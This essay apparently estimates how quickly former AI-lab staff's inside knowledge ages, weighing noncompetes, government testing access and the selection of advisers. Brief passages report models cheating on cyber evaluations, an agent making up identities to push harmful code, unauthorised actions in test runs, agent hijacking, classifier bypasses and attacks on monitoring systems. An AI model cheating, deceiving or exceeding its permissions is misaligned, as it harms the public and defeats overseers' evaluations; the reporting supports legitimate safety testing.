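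Benchmarks may understate how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, because they have qualities that benchmarks miss. It also predicts that Chinese open-weight labs will run into funding trouble, possibly later in 2026, and that this will affect their models three to nine months later. The lag could then widen, and former employees' knowledge of capabilities would remain inside knowledge for longer.

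A method can stay secret for longer than the ability it produces, because rivals can copy the ability through distillation without learning the method. OpenAI's reasoning method is the case with the clearest dates. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that rivalled o1, in January 2025, at least 14 months after OpenAI had an early version of o1. Only about four of those months came after o1's release, so the release seems to have exposed the method, because rivals could then see that it worked and knew what to look for.

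The economist Edwin Mansfield (1985) found something similar in other industries. In data from 100 American firms, the details of a new product or process generally leaked out within about a year. Decisions to develop something new took longer to leak, generally reaching rivals within 12 to 18 months on average. Converting the one-year figure into a half-life requires a guess about what "generally" means. If a year is the average time a detail takes to leak, the half-life is about eight months. If 90% of details leak within a year, the half-life is under four months. The six months assumed earlier for a training method falls between these two estimates.

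Studies that count citations give much longer times. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found that the most common lag before one firm cited another's scientific papers was 3.3 years, and 4.8 years for technology. These lags include the time the second firm took to use the idea and write it up, so they are a poor measure of when its staff first heard of it. Mansfield's figures are more useful for AI, though the firms in his study worked at a 1980s pace.

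Mansfield measured leaks to rivals, who often know things that the public doesn't, partly because staff change jobs. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to data from the talent-tracking firm Zeki that Fortune (2026) reported. A company can't easily keep a method from its competitors when most of its departing researchers join three of them. These job moves don't inform the government, so a fact may be widely known in San Francisco and still be news to a minister. For officials, *d* is therefore the time until something is public, which is longer than the time until competitors know it.

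Companies can also lengthen *d* deliberately. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. Someone who left just after finishing such a paper would know its results at least six months before the public did, whereas before the embargo the paper might have been out within weeks.

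### Facts that change overnight

What former employees know about how a company works goes out of date suddenly rather than gradually. A fact such as "the safety team can delay a release" stays true until somebody drops the policy or closes the team, and then it is wrong. If a company changes a given policy once every two years on average, the policy has about a 61% chance of surviving the first year after an employee leaves. An official should check whether the policy is still in place, which may take one phone call, rather than treat the former employee's account as 61% true.

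DeepMind's embargo was a change of this kind. Irving left the lab in December 2023, so if he had described its publication habits from memory in 2025, he would presumably have made it sound more open than it was by then.

Fortune (2026) reported on 10 August that DeepMind's Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines in a few months. DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritise coding. An employee who left in the spring and told an official when to expect the model could have been wrong by August.

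But that same leaver might have been less surprised by the exit than everyone else. Three current employees and one former one told Fortune that tensions had been building inside the lab beforehand. The leaver's knowledge of dates and organisation charts went out of date almost at once, but their sense that something was wrong became more useful. Similarly, knowledge about particular people is valuable while those people stay in charge and nearly worthless the day they go, as lobbyists find when the politician they used to work for leaves office.

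### Skills that last longer

The evidence on how long tacit skill lasts is indirect, and the most useful comes from tasks in METR's November update that have no answer a computer can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article attributes the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, to reinforcement learning, which is hard to apply to work such as choosing a research direction.

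If models still can't design a good test, people who can are still scarce, and a leaver who learned to do it at a lab has probably kept much of that value. But METR notes that when AI agents complete a software task, they are typically several times faster than human experts. If a government hired someone mainly to write training code, that skill would lose value quickly. The decay formula doesn't account for skills that lose value because AI can do the work, even though the knowledge is still true and unpublished.

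METR's procedure shows what judgement about tests involves. Its staff run each model six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all. They choose the model's tools, check whether it ran out of its text allowance before finishing, and review suspicious runs by hand to see whether it got the score without doing the work. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. When a company reports a disappointing score, someone who has done this work knows to ask whether the model had a large enough text allowance to finish. When the score is spectacular, they know to ask whether anybody read the transcripts. Both questions were useful in 2024 and still are, even though every model has changed.

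Hands-on skill at the frontier seems to fade much sooner. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that a former DeepMind employee told a reporter that even six months away can significantly affect someone's ability to contribute to AI development or lead it. The employee was complaining about a contract that keeps people out of work, so had a reason to stress the harm. The claim is still easy to believe, because someone who has never trained a model with this year's methods will lack a feel for them.

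So people who leave a lab probably lose the ability to run a frontier project long before they lose the ability to judge one. Irving's move towards broader advice at UK AISI fits this, although his growing seniority could also explain it. A better test, which nobody seems to have run, would give the same evaluation problems to current lab staff and to people who left one, three and five years ago.

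### The kinds of knowledge compared

The next table uses the formula to give a rough picture of all six kinds of inside knowledge. The half-lives, in months, are guesses, and only the first two rows and the secrecy figure for plans have much evidence behind them. The last two columns are for someone who left a year ago.

| Kind of knowledge | Stays true (h) | Stays secret (d) | Combined (H) | Still true and secret after a year | Still true after a year |
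|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What unreleased models can do | 4 | 2 | 1.3 | Under 1% | 13% |
| Training methods | 12 | 6 | 4 | 13% | 50% |
| Safety problems and fixes | 12 | 12 | 6 | 25% | 50% |
| Plans and release dates | 3 | 12 | 2.4 | 3% | 6% |
| How the company decides | 18 | 36 | 12 | 50% | 63% |
| Tacit skill | 60 | No limit | 60 | 87% | 87% |

Knowledge of unreleased models goes out of date first, because the company releases them and then improves on them. In this row, "true" means the model is still a fair guide to the best the company has. The four-month figure comes from METR's doubling time, and the two-month figure comes from the gaps before release in 2026, most of which were at least six or seven weeks. A few earlier secrets, such as o1, lasted much longer.

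Plans are different because they can go out of date long before rivals learn of them. The firms Mansfield studied kept development decisions from rivals for longer than product details, and his figures allow a half-life of about a year at most. But a compute budget or a release date can change in a week, so an official who hears about a plan from someone who left six months ago should treat it as a record of what the lab intended at the time.

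The guess for safety problems assumes that a fault in how a model behaves lasts about as long as the training method that caused it, and that companies publish less about their faults than about their successes. Both assumptions could be wrong. A company that finds a serious fault has a strong reason to fix it quickly, which would shorten *h*, but similar faults may appear in later models because the underlying method is the same. A former employee can therefore probably still give useful advice, even after the original fault is fixed, by telling officials to look for similar ones.

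In the last two rows, the contrast with the other rows matters more than the numbers. Shlegeris, whose 2.5-month estimate was for current employees, ranked safety work and corporate attitudes highest, and the table mostly shows knowledge of these aging more slowly. If he is right about what matters, the knowledge governments should want most from former employees is also among the slowest to go out of date. A government that wants to know what the next model will do needs a source with much more recent knowledge.

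### What employers and courts imply

Employers have to judge how long a departing researcher's knowledge could help a rival, and some write that judgment into contracts. A noncompete bars someone from working for rivals for a set time after leaving, sometimes with pay, which is called garden leave. At DeepMind in Britain, people working on the Gemini models have often faced six-month restrictions and senior researchers a year, according to former employees' accounts summarised by TechSpot. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes one former employee who called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would want to sign somebody to start that far ahead.

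With the four-month half-life from the worked example, about 35% of a researcher's special knowledge of methods would be left after six months and 13% after a year. A year therefore looks like a sensible point at which to stop paying someone not to work. DeepMind pays full salary during garden leave, so it presumably believes the delay is worth a year's pay. That makes its terms better evidence of how long inside knowledge stays valuable than an unpaid ban would be. But part of the benefit to DeepMind is keeping a good researcher from a rival, whatever that person remembers.

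American judges faced the same problem in the early days of the internet. In *DoubleClick v. Henderson* (1997), a New York court barred two executives of an internet advertising company, who had planned a rival firm while still employed, from competing for six months. The judge rejected a one-year ban because the industry was changing so fast that their knowledge would lose most of its value before the year was over. In *EarthWeb v. Schlack* (1999), a federal judge in New York found a one-year noncompete too long for a website content manager whose job had depended on keeping up with daily changes online.

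These rulings are the closest courts have come to estimating the half-life of inside knowledge, and they suggest it is well under a year. But they are old and concern advertising sales and website content. The court in *DoubleClick* chose six months partly because of how the two executives had behaved, so that period isn't a clean estimate of how long their knowledge would stay useful.

Courts in the AI cases of 2025 and 2026 have said less about time. The most relevant case is Palantir's suit against three former employees who went to Percepta, an AI start-up. Palantir sells data and AI software and is not a frontier lab. In November 2025 the parties agreed to an interim order that kept two engineers from working for Percepta. Midpage's *Espionage Thriller or Fair Competition?* reports that, under a "time-served" provision, any noncompete the court later imposed would be shortened by the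 time they had already sat out. In February 2026 the judge let all three work there. *Judge Says Palantir Noncompete Language Is Too Restrictive* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the court found evidence that they might have solicited colleagues and mishandled files, but held that Palantir's noncompete was too broad. The court barred two of them from recruiting Palantir's staff and ordered the third to respect her confidentiality obligations.

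Lawyers read the case as a warning about old contract language. *Non-compete Enforceability in the AI Sector* (Kohler, Neal and colleagues, 2026) drew lessons for organisations that still use template noncompetes written before modern AI, and Seward & Kissel's *Employment Litigation Roundup* (2026) also stressed the court's refusal to enforce a broad ban. The court objected to the restriction's breadth, so its ruling does little to show how long an AI engineer's knowledge lasts. The delay is more informative, because the engineers lost about three months to the interim order before any judge ruled on the noncompete. If their knowledge had a four-month half-life, around 40% of whatever special knowledge they had brought would have gone out of date in that time.

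Other companies have relied on trade-secret law, which protects information for as long as it stays secret, so no one has to guess how long protection should last. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes this to fierce competition for engineers and the weakness of other legal protection for AI technology. Two rulings in 2026 did not depend on how old the information was. On 15 June a federal judge dismissed a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI, finding that it had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take its secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). In April another Californian judge issued a preliminary injunction that stopped a supplier of data to AI companies from using, disclosing or destroying confidential information it had allegedly obtained by interviewing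 and then hiring a rival supplier's employee, Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) reported.

More basically, contract lengths are weak evidence of how fast knowledge ages because they depend on who has the power to set them. British courts enforce a noncompete if it is a reasonable way to protect the employer's business, while California bans noncompetes. A Google researcher in London may therefore have to wait a year to join OpenAI, while a colleague doing the same work in California can start immediately. There is no reason to think the Californian's knowledge is worth less. HR Grapevine reported that a former Google employee knew colleagues who had considered moving from Britain to California to escape the terms, and that the former employee called the requirement an "abuse of power".

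Contracts protect commercially valuable knowledge, but regulators want a different kind. A rival would pay for a training recipe that saves it three months, then lose interest once it had caught up. An account of how managers reacted when a model failed a safety test would be of little use to a rival but might help a regulator for years. So a six-month noncompete is a rough guide to how long DeepMind thinks a recipe stays valuable, but not to whether an official should listen to someone who left three years ago.

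An ordinary noncompete shouldn't stop someone who leaves a lab from joining a ministry, because a ministry is not a competitor. But TechRepublic reported that DeepMind's garden leave bars people from taking any other role. Unless the company agreed to release them, senior researchers on a full year of garden leave would join a government having last worked with models a tenth as capable as the current ones, by METR's measure. Perhaps an eighth of their knowledge of training methods would still be both true and secret.

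## How former staff keep informed after leaving

The half-lives calculated so far do not account for what people learn about a lab after leaving it. Former staff read what the companies publish and talk to friends who still work there, and those who join a government testing office may work with new models before the public does.

How much they need to learn depends on how fast they are losing what they had. Suppose a leaver relearns a share *r* of the original stock of knowledge each month, and the stock has a half-life of *H* months. Whatever its starting size, it settles at about

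r / (1 − 2^(−1/H))

If *r* is 5%, which is a guess, a former employee's knowledge of training methods that is both accurate and still secret levels off at about 31% of what they had on their last day, using the four-month half-life assumed earlier. Accurate knowledge in general, whether or not it is secret, has a 12-month half-life and levels off at about 89%. Keeping their knowledge at its last-day level would require an *r* of 16% a month for the secrets and just under 6% for accurate knowledge in general. After a couple of years, what they know depends almost entirely on what they are still learning and hardly at all on when they left.

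The formula wrongly treats all knowledge as interchangeable, though. For example, gossip from a friend can't replace a forgotten training recipe, and a week of testing a model won't show who at the company decides when to release it.

### Reading with a trained eye

Companies publish system cards (documents on a new model's tests and risks), risk reports and some research. These usually appear weeks after staff first use a model. Companies take months to publish their methods, if they publish them at all.

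Former staff read the same documents as everyone else but know what to look for. In 2026, UK AISI found that the usual caps on how much computing power an AI agent may use in a test affect its measured ability and even how fast the frontier seems to be moving. In July, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An official who reads that a new model solved most of a set of hacking tasks may simply note the score. Someone who has run such tests will look for the cap and ask who checked for cheating, even long after leaving the lab.

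Former staff can't read what companies don't publish, and what companies do release may be getting less informative. Shlegeris points out that companies increasingly sell finished applications, such as coding agents, in which the user can't be quite sure what the underlying model is doing. Former staff who could once have guessed a good deal about a model's training by experimenting with it will learn less from these applications.

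### Friends who stayed

Friends pass on things that nobody writes down, such as who has fallen out with whom, which projects have momentum and how worried people are. This news can be only days old. Friends mostly share what their employer would approve of, which limits what former staff can learn this way, though for Shlegeris that still includes a fair amount that is not widely known.

Despite all this reading and talking, he still doesn't know how companies train their reasoning models, and in particular whether training a model on its final answers also changes the reasoning it writes out beforehand. This matters a lot because safety staff read that reasoning to catch a model misbehaving. If a researcher who talks to lab staff all the time can't find out, a former employee with a few old friends probably can't either.

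Friends may also become more careful around someone who joins a ministry, since a remark over dinner could end up in a briefing. Friends also tend to think alike. Someone who left a safety team mostly knows other safety people, and when three of them repeat the same worry, it may all come from a single rumour.

Former staff stay slightly better informed when their old colleagues move to other labs. People who leave DeepMind now mostly join one of three rivals, so someone who left earlier may have friends at all four companies and hear about labs they never worked for. But the friends who moved probably kept the opinions they had at DeepMind.

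Shlegeris thinks he currently learns enough as an outsider to make reasonable decisions, but he doubts this will last. Once AI speeds up research, being two months behind could make much of an outsider's work irrelevant, and companies might make irreversible decisions before the public has a say. An adviser who relies on what a friend mentioned months ago would have the same problem.

### What government testers see

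Officials in a testing office get information they couldn't get from reading or gossip. Beaumont (2025), then UK AISI's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had tested more than 30 models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The counts aren't comparable, because CAISI may have evaluated the same model several times.

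The most detailed accounts of this access come from the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work that began in May 2025 and ran until the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI gave the British testers prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, "helpful-only" models, and access to the written-out reasoning of the models it uses as safety monitors. It also switched off particular protections so that the testers could attack the others separately.

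Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both governments' testers received models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and live scores from the classifiers (programs that flag harmful requests). The testers were in touch with Anthropic every day at critical phases. Companies have an interest in looking cooperative, but UK AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

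British access continued into 2026. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos Preview. It published its findings about seven weeks after Anthropic's staff started using the model. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that UK AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

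| Model or product | Tester | What the testers had | Timing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | UK AISI | Safeguard prototypes, helpful-only models | About two months before release | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Early access, then the released product | July 2025 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | UK AISI | Safeguard prototypes, helpful-only models | About three months before release | OpenAI |
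| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Both | Several versions of the classifiers | Before release, 2025 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | Pre-release snapshot, for alignment tests | Findings published November 2025 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | The model, for cyber tests | Findings six days after the announcement | The New York Times |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | The model | Before release, 2026 | IT Pro |
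| Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | Nothing before release | Launched 1 September 2026 | IT Pro |

The testers also learn how a company responds when they report a flaw. CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent that at first looked useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. After British and American testers found an attack that got past Anthropic's classifiers, the company redesigned its safeguards instead of patching that one hole.

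Shlegeris ranked this sort of knowledge among the most valuable that lab employees have, and in this case officials got it first-hand. A security hole is the easy case, though, because everybody at the company wants it closed and closing it may take a day. Officials learn much less about what managers do when a worrying result would delay a launch.

### What testing leaves out

The biggest omission is training. According to The New York Times, UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train and create the leading models. On its *About* page, however, AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if "development approaches" means how companies build safeguards and make decisions about safety, which is what OpenAI and Anthropic describe sharing. AISI's partnership with Google DeepMind, launched in late 2025, goes a little further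 by including shared data and joint papers. Even so, the training knowledge of a former lab researcher at UK AISI probably ages at nearly the full rate.

Testers don't automatically learn a company's plans or how it divides its computing power. They may never see a model that a company keeps for its own research, although CAISI has seen some unreleased models and UK AISI has begun attacking the monitoring systems frontier companies use internally.

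Access can also stop, as it did when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. The institute had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. British testers could still use Claude Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model, but this public version blocks the sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos allows (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The testers could see the model's general capabilities but had a much poorer view of the dangerous abilities they are meant to measure.

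Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. An official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. He was "very confident" about the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

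The interruption lasted about six weeks. METR's time horizon would grow by roughly 30% in that time, which is not much to fall behind. Losing access before launch mattered more, because a company can still change its safeguards then. Companies do not have to give that access, since Britain had announced no mandatory testing as of August 2026, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. American access also depends on agreements, and CAISI has already renegotiated its older ones to match the Trump administration's priorities.

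### Who falls behind

Despite these gaps, an official with current testing access may well know more about frontier AI than they did when they left a lab. They see new models from several companies every few months, while a lab employee mostly sees one company's. Sometimes they know things that the developer doesn't. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and 17 of those actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent made up several identities while trying to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. Ticong reported that in early September Anthropic had yet to complete its separate review of the institute's transcripts, so for a few weeks civil servants probably knew the most about this episode.

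Outside advisers and witnesses lack the access to unreleased models that government AI institutes can get. When Saunders discussed o1 in the Senate in September 2024, he relied on what OpenAI had published. The British and American institutes then tested the full version of o1 before its release that December. An official at either institute who had left OpenAI on the same day as Saunders would by then have known far more about its models. The decay rates therefore apply most fully to outside advisers, whose past work at a lab is often the main reason people listen to them.

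TIME (2024) reported that Leung quit OpenAI in October 2023 to join UK AISI. When she became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, her knowledge of the company was probably 22 months old. If she had learned nothing new about OpenAI since leaving, she would have known the company only as it was when GPT-4 was its best public model.

GPT-5 came out in the month of her appointment, and her institute had been trying to break its safeguards since May. The institute had also worked on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. She was almost certainly better informed about what models could do, and how well their safeguards held, than on her last day at OpenAI. She kept her institute post, and in December the government quoted her in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, about a report based on two years of the institute's tests.

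Leung worked on governance at OpenAI, and testing does little to keep that knowledge current. If knowledge of how a company makes decisions has the 18-month half-life guessed earlier, about 43% of hers would still have been true. The real figure may have been lower, because OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and most of that board then left. So the inference holds for her knowledge of models and safeguards, but not for governance, the subject she had known best.

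The case is limited evidence because what she told Starmer is private and she may have spent little time with the test results herself. It also does not show how much her years at OpenAI still mattered by then. Beaumont, who became the institute's interim director that autumn, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, had held government roles since 2007 and could see the same results. If he could have briefed the prime minister equally well, former lab staff may matter more for running the tests than for explaining them.

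Former lab employees who join a testing office lose their access when they leave it, and their knowledge starts to age again. An official weighing Irving's advice in 2028 should judge how old his knowledge is from the day he gave up his access at the institute rather than the day he left DeepMind.

### Keeping officials up to date

Hands-on research keeps former lab staff current with the least extra effort, because the institute has to do it anyway. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated method for generating attacks that work against the best-defended AI systems. Its staff have worked with Anthropic to study how a small amount of poisoned data can corrupt a model, and they have priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. People who do this work know how this year's models fail, but it won't keep them current on how a lab trains a frontier model, for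 the reasons Irving gave.

Governments could instead keep replacing people. Suppose a testing office hired only straight from labs, for fixed terms, with start dates spread evenly. On an average day, the staff's knowledge of training methods would look like this, using the same half-lives of 12 and four months:

| Length of term | Share still true | Share still true and secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 72% | 42% |
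| 2 years | 54% | 24% |
| 3 years | 42% | 16% |

Rotation is an inefficient way to hold on to secrets. Even with one-year terms, which would barely give people time to learn how a government works, more than half of the secrets would be gone. Two- or three-year terms look reasonable if the aim is only to have people whose general picture of lab work is roughly right.

Several UK AISI staff told The New York Times that they were doing a government "tour of duty". Many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for salaries capped at £145,000 a year, though the cap doesn't apply to senior leaders. Low pay may lead staff to rotate without anyone planning it, but it also makes each replacement harder to find.

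The best evidence on turnover concerns senior staff. Leung stayed in her full-time post for about three years and Irving for a little over two. UK AISI has had three directors since the summer of 2025, none of whom came from a frontier lab. Neither institute seems to publish a staff-wide departure rate, but UK AISI had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than 100 two years later, so about two-thirds or more of them had been there for two years or less. Some came from universities and intelligence agencies, so new arrivals don't always bring recent lab knowledge.

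In Washington, the risk is that staff spend less time working with the models. By October 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI, Reuters reported. By November some CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If senior testers spend their days in policy meetings, they will gain influence over decisions, but their knowledge of current models will start to age.

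Secondments to labs could fill the gap that testing leaves, but the existing plans exchange staff between governments. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to make transfers of experts possible, and in 2025 their governments again promised to exchange talent between the two, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. These exchanges share knowledge between governments but don't refresh anybody's knowledge of a lab. Sending an official to work on a lab's training team for six months would, but neither institute appears to have announced a scheme for that. DeepMind's joint research with UK AISI comes closest, because researchers from both work on the same problems.

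## Who leaves, and which leavers reach governments

A leaver who keeps up with new models can give officials accurate facts and still hold opinions that few former colleagues share. How likely that is depends on who leaves, why they leave, and which of them talk to officials.

### Where leavers go

Most researchers who leave a frontier lab seem to go to another one. In the Zeki data on Google DeepMind, 60% of recent leavers joined Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) does not break down the other 40%. Several prominent leavers founded start-ups, including David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who left with three colleagues.

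Government can account for only a small part of the rest. Zeki tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. If a tenth of them left in a year, about 2,100 people would be leaving. UK AISI has only a little over 100 technical staff, and not all of them came from labs.

Some companies lose people much faster than others. The table combines Zeki's figures with those of the venture capital firm SignalFire, which Fortune (2025) reported.

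| Company | Hires for each departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | Share of recent hires who stayed (SignalFire, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 | Not given | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2, down from 12 in 2023 | 27% | 78% |

Zeki's growth rates and ratios of hires to departures give a rough departure rate. If a company makes *R* hires for each departure and grows by a share *g* in a year, its departures that year equal g/(R − 1) of its starting staff. This is about 21% for OpenAI and 7% for Anthropic. The growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025, so the gap between the companies is more reliable than either percentage. DeepMind's ratio has changed too quickly for this calculation to be useful.

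OpenAI produces perhaps three times as many leavers for its size as Anthropic, so a random group of leavers would overrepresent OpenAI. The leavers who advise governments fit this pattern. Leung, Irving, Christiano, Saunders and Kokotajlo all worked at OpenAI at some point, and none of them went from Anthropic to advising officials. An official who heard only these five would learn a lot about OpenAI before mid-2024 and nothing first-hand about Anthropic.

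Zeki's data also omit some of the people governments hire, because the firm counts research scientists and engineers but not managers, executives or non-technical staff. Leung, who ran a governance team, would probably not appear in the data.

### OpenAI's safety staff

The best-known exodus from a lab took place in 2024 among the people at OpenAI who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most valuable work as well as people. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had worked on this and only about 16 were left. The count is his own, made four months after he quit. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up", but said he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons.

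By Kokotajlo's count, 14 of OpenAI's 30 safety staff left in roughly eight months. At the later company-wide rate of 21% a year, about four would have left. If his count is right and that rate is a fair guide to 2024, safety staff left about three times as fast as their colleagues that year.

Goldman named ten people who had left OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. At least five of the ten went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own company. Only Collin Burns appears to have reached government, and he stayed only a few days at CAISI in 2026.

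OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, though some of its members moved to other teams and continued similar work. In February 2026 the company also disbanded its mission alignment team, according to CNN's *AI researchers are sounding the alarm on their way out the door* (2026). Nobody seems to have updated Kokotajlo's count of 16. OpenAI still employs people with titles such as head of safety and research manager for alignment, so the number is not zero, but it could be higher or lower than in 2024.

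### The reasons people give

Money explains many of the moves between companies. A DeepMind employee quoted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs", meaning companies that had not yet sold shares to the public. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers expect AI to automate part of their work and want to be paid while they are still scarce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly worried about people joining for the money and not the mission.

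Others leave because they want more computing power, or more say over what gets built. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Some are tired. Another engineer described 60-hour weeks, and Lilian Weng gave her health as a reason for leaving the start-up she co-founded, days before news broke that she was returning to OpenAI.

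Some people leave because they disagree with their employer. Alex Turner, who spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June 2026 over Google's deal to supply its models to the Pentagon, after months of arguing against it inside the company. Three months earlier, Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, resigned on "principle" over that company's Pentagon partnership, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Both objected to how the US government would use AI, so they seem unlikely to take a job with it soon.

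Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he objected to the whole enterprise. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). A few researchers have left mainly to speak freely, including Geoffrey Hinton, who quit Google in May 2023 (Fortune, 2026). Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 because he wanted more freedom to publish, and later founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies from outside.

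Irving gave a different reason for joining UK AISI in *Why I joined AISI*. He wrote that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI, and that senior people were even scarcer in technical work close to policy than in safety work inside labs. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought the institute was the better choice. He believed that most lab employees and leaders meant well, but he admitted some unease because safety research in a lab also speeds up AI, which he had found hard to live with day to day.

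Irving wasn't protesting, then, but he was worried, and any survey would count him as such. He also thought governments could help, which not everyone in the labs believes. A conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year made up Coxon's mind, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese account of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees. By his account, some of the people involved no longer expected regulation to arrive in time, and expected even less of international cooperation.

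People who think that way have little reason to join a ministry, so governments probably hear from leavers who are unusually hopeful about what governments can do. This optimism could matter more for policy than any excess worry, because an adviser who overrates regulation may propose the wrong policy even if they understand the problem correctly.

The reasons that leavers publish are also a skewed sample of their actual reasons. People who leave for a better offer rarely write an essay about it, whereas Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Zeki's figures suggest that most leavers change employer and keep building AI, but an official who judged the labs by their famous resignations would think that most leave in protest.

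### How a minority becomes a majority

A selection effect is the distortion that arises when the people we hear from differ systematically from the group they are supposed to represent. A hypothetical lab illustrates how large this distortion can be.

Suppose the lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 200 are seriously worried about the risks of AI. Over a few years, 25% of the worried staff and 10% of the rest leave. About 20% of the worried leavers then advise governments, but only 2.5% of the other leavers do, because most of them have gone to a rival.

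| Group | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Leavers | 50 | 80 | 38% |
| Government advisers | 10 | 2 | 83% |

One employee in five is worried, but five advisers in six are. Nobody has lied or tried to stack the panel.

The effect is easier to follow in odds. Among staff the odds that someone is worried are 1 to 4. Worried people are 2.5 times as likely to leave, which raises the odds to 1 to 1.6. Worried leavers are eight times as likely as other leavers to become advisers, and this raises them to 5 to 1. In general,

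odds among advisers = odds among staff × ratio of leaving rates × ratio of advising rates

Because the ratios multiply, two moderate preferences can produce a very lopsided panel. Here the second ratio accounts for most of the imbalance. Better data on resignations alone wouldn't fix the problem, because officials would also need to know which leavers become advisers.

If the official knew these probabilities, they could correct the distortion as pollsters do, by weighting each adviser by one divided by their chance of becoming an adviser. That chance was 25% × 20% = 5% for each worried employee and 10% × 2.5% = 0.25% for each of the others. A worried adviser therefore represents 20 employees, and an adviser who isn't worried represents 400. The ten worried advisers represent 200 staff and the other two represent 800, so the weighted share of worried staff is 20%, as it was in the lab.

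The correction is unreliable even when the probabilities are right, because two people stand in for 800. If one of those two had not become an adviser, the same calculation would give 33%. With a third unworried adviser, it would give 14%. No weights can correct a panel that has no unworried advisers.

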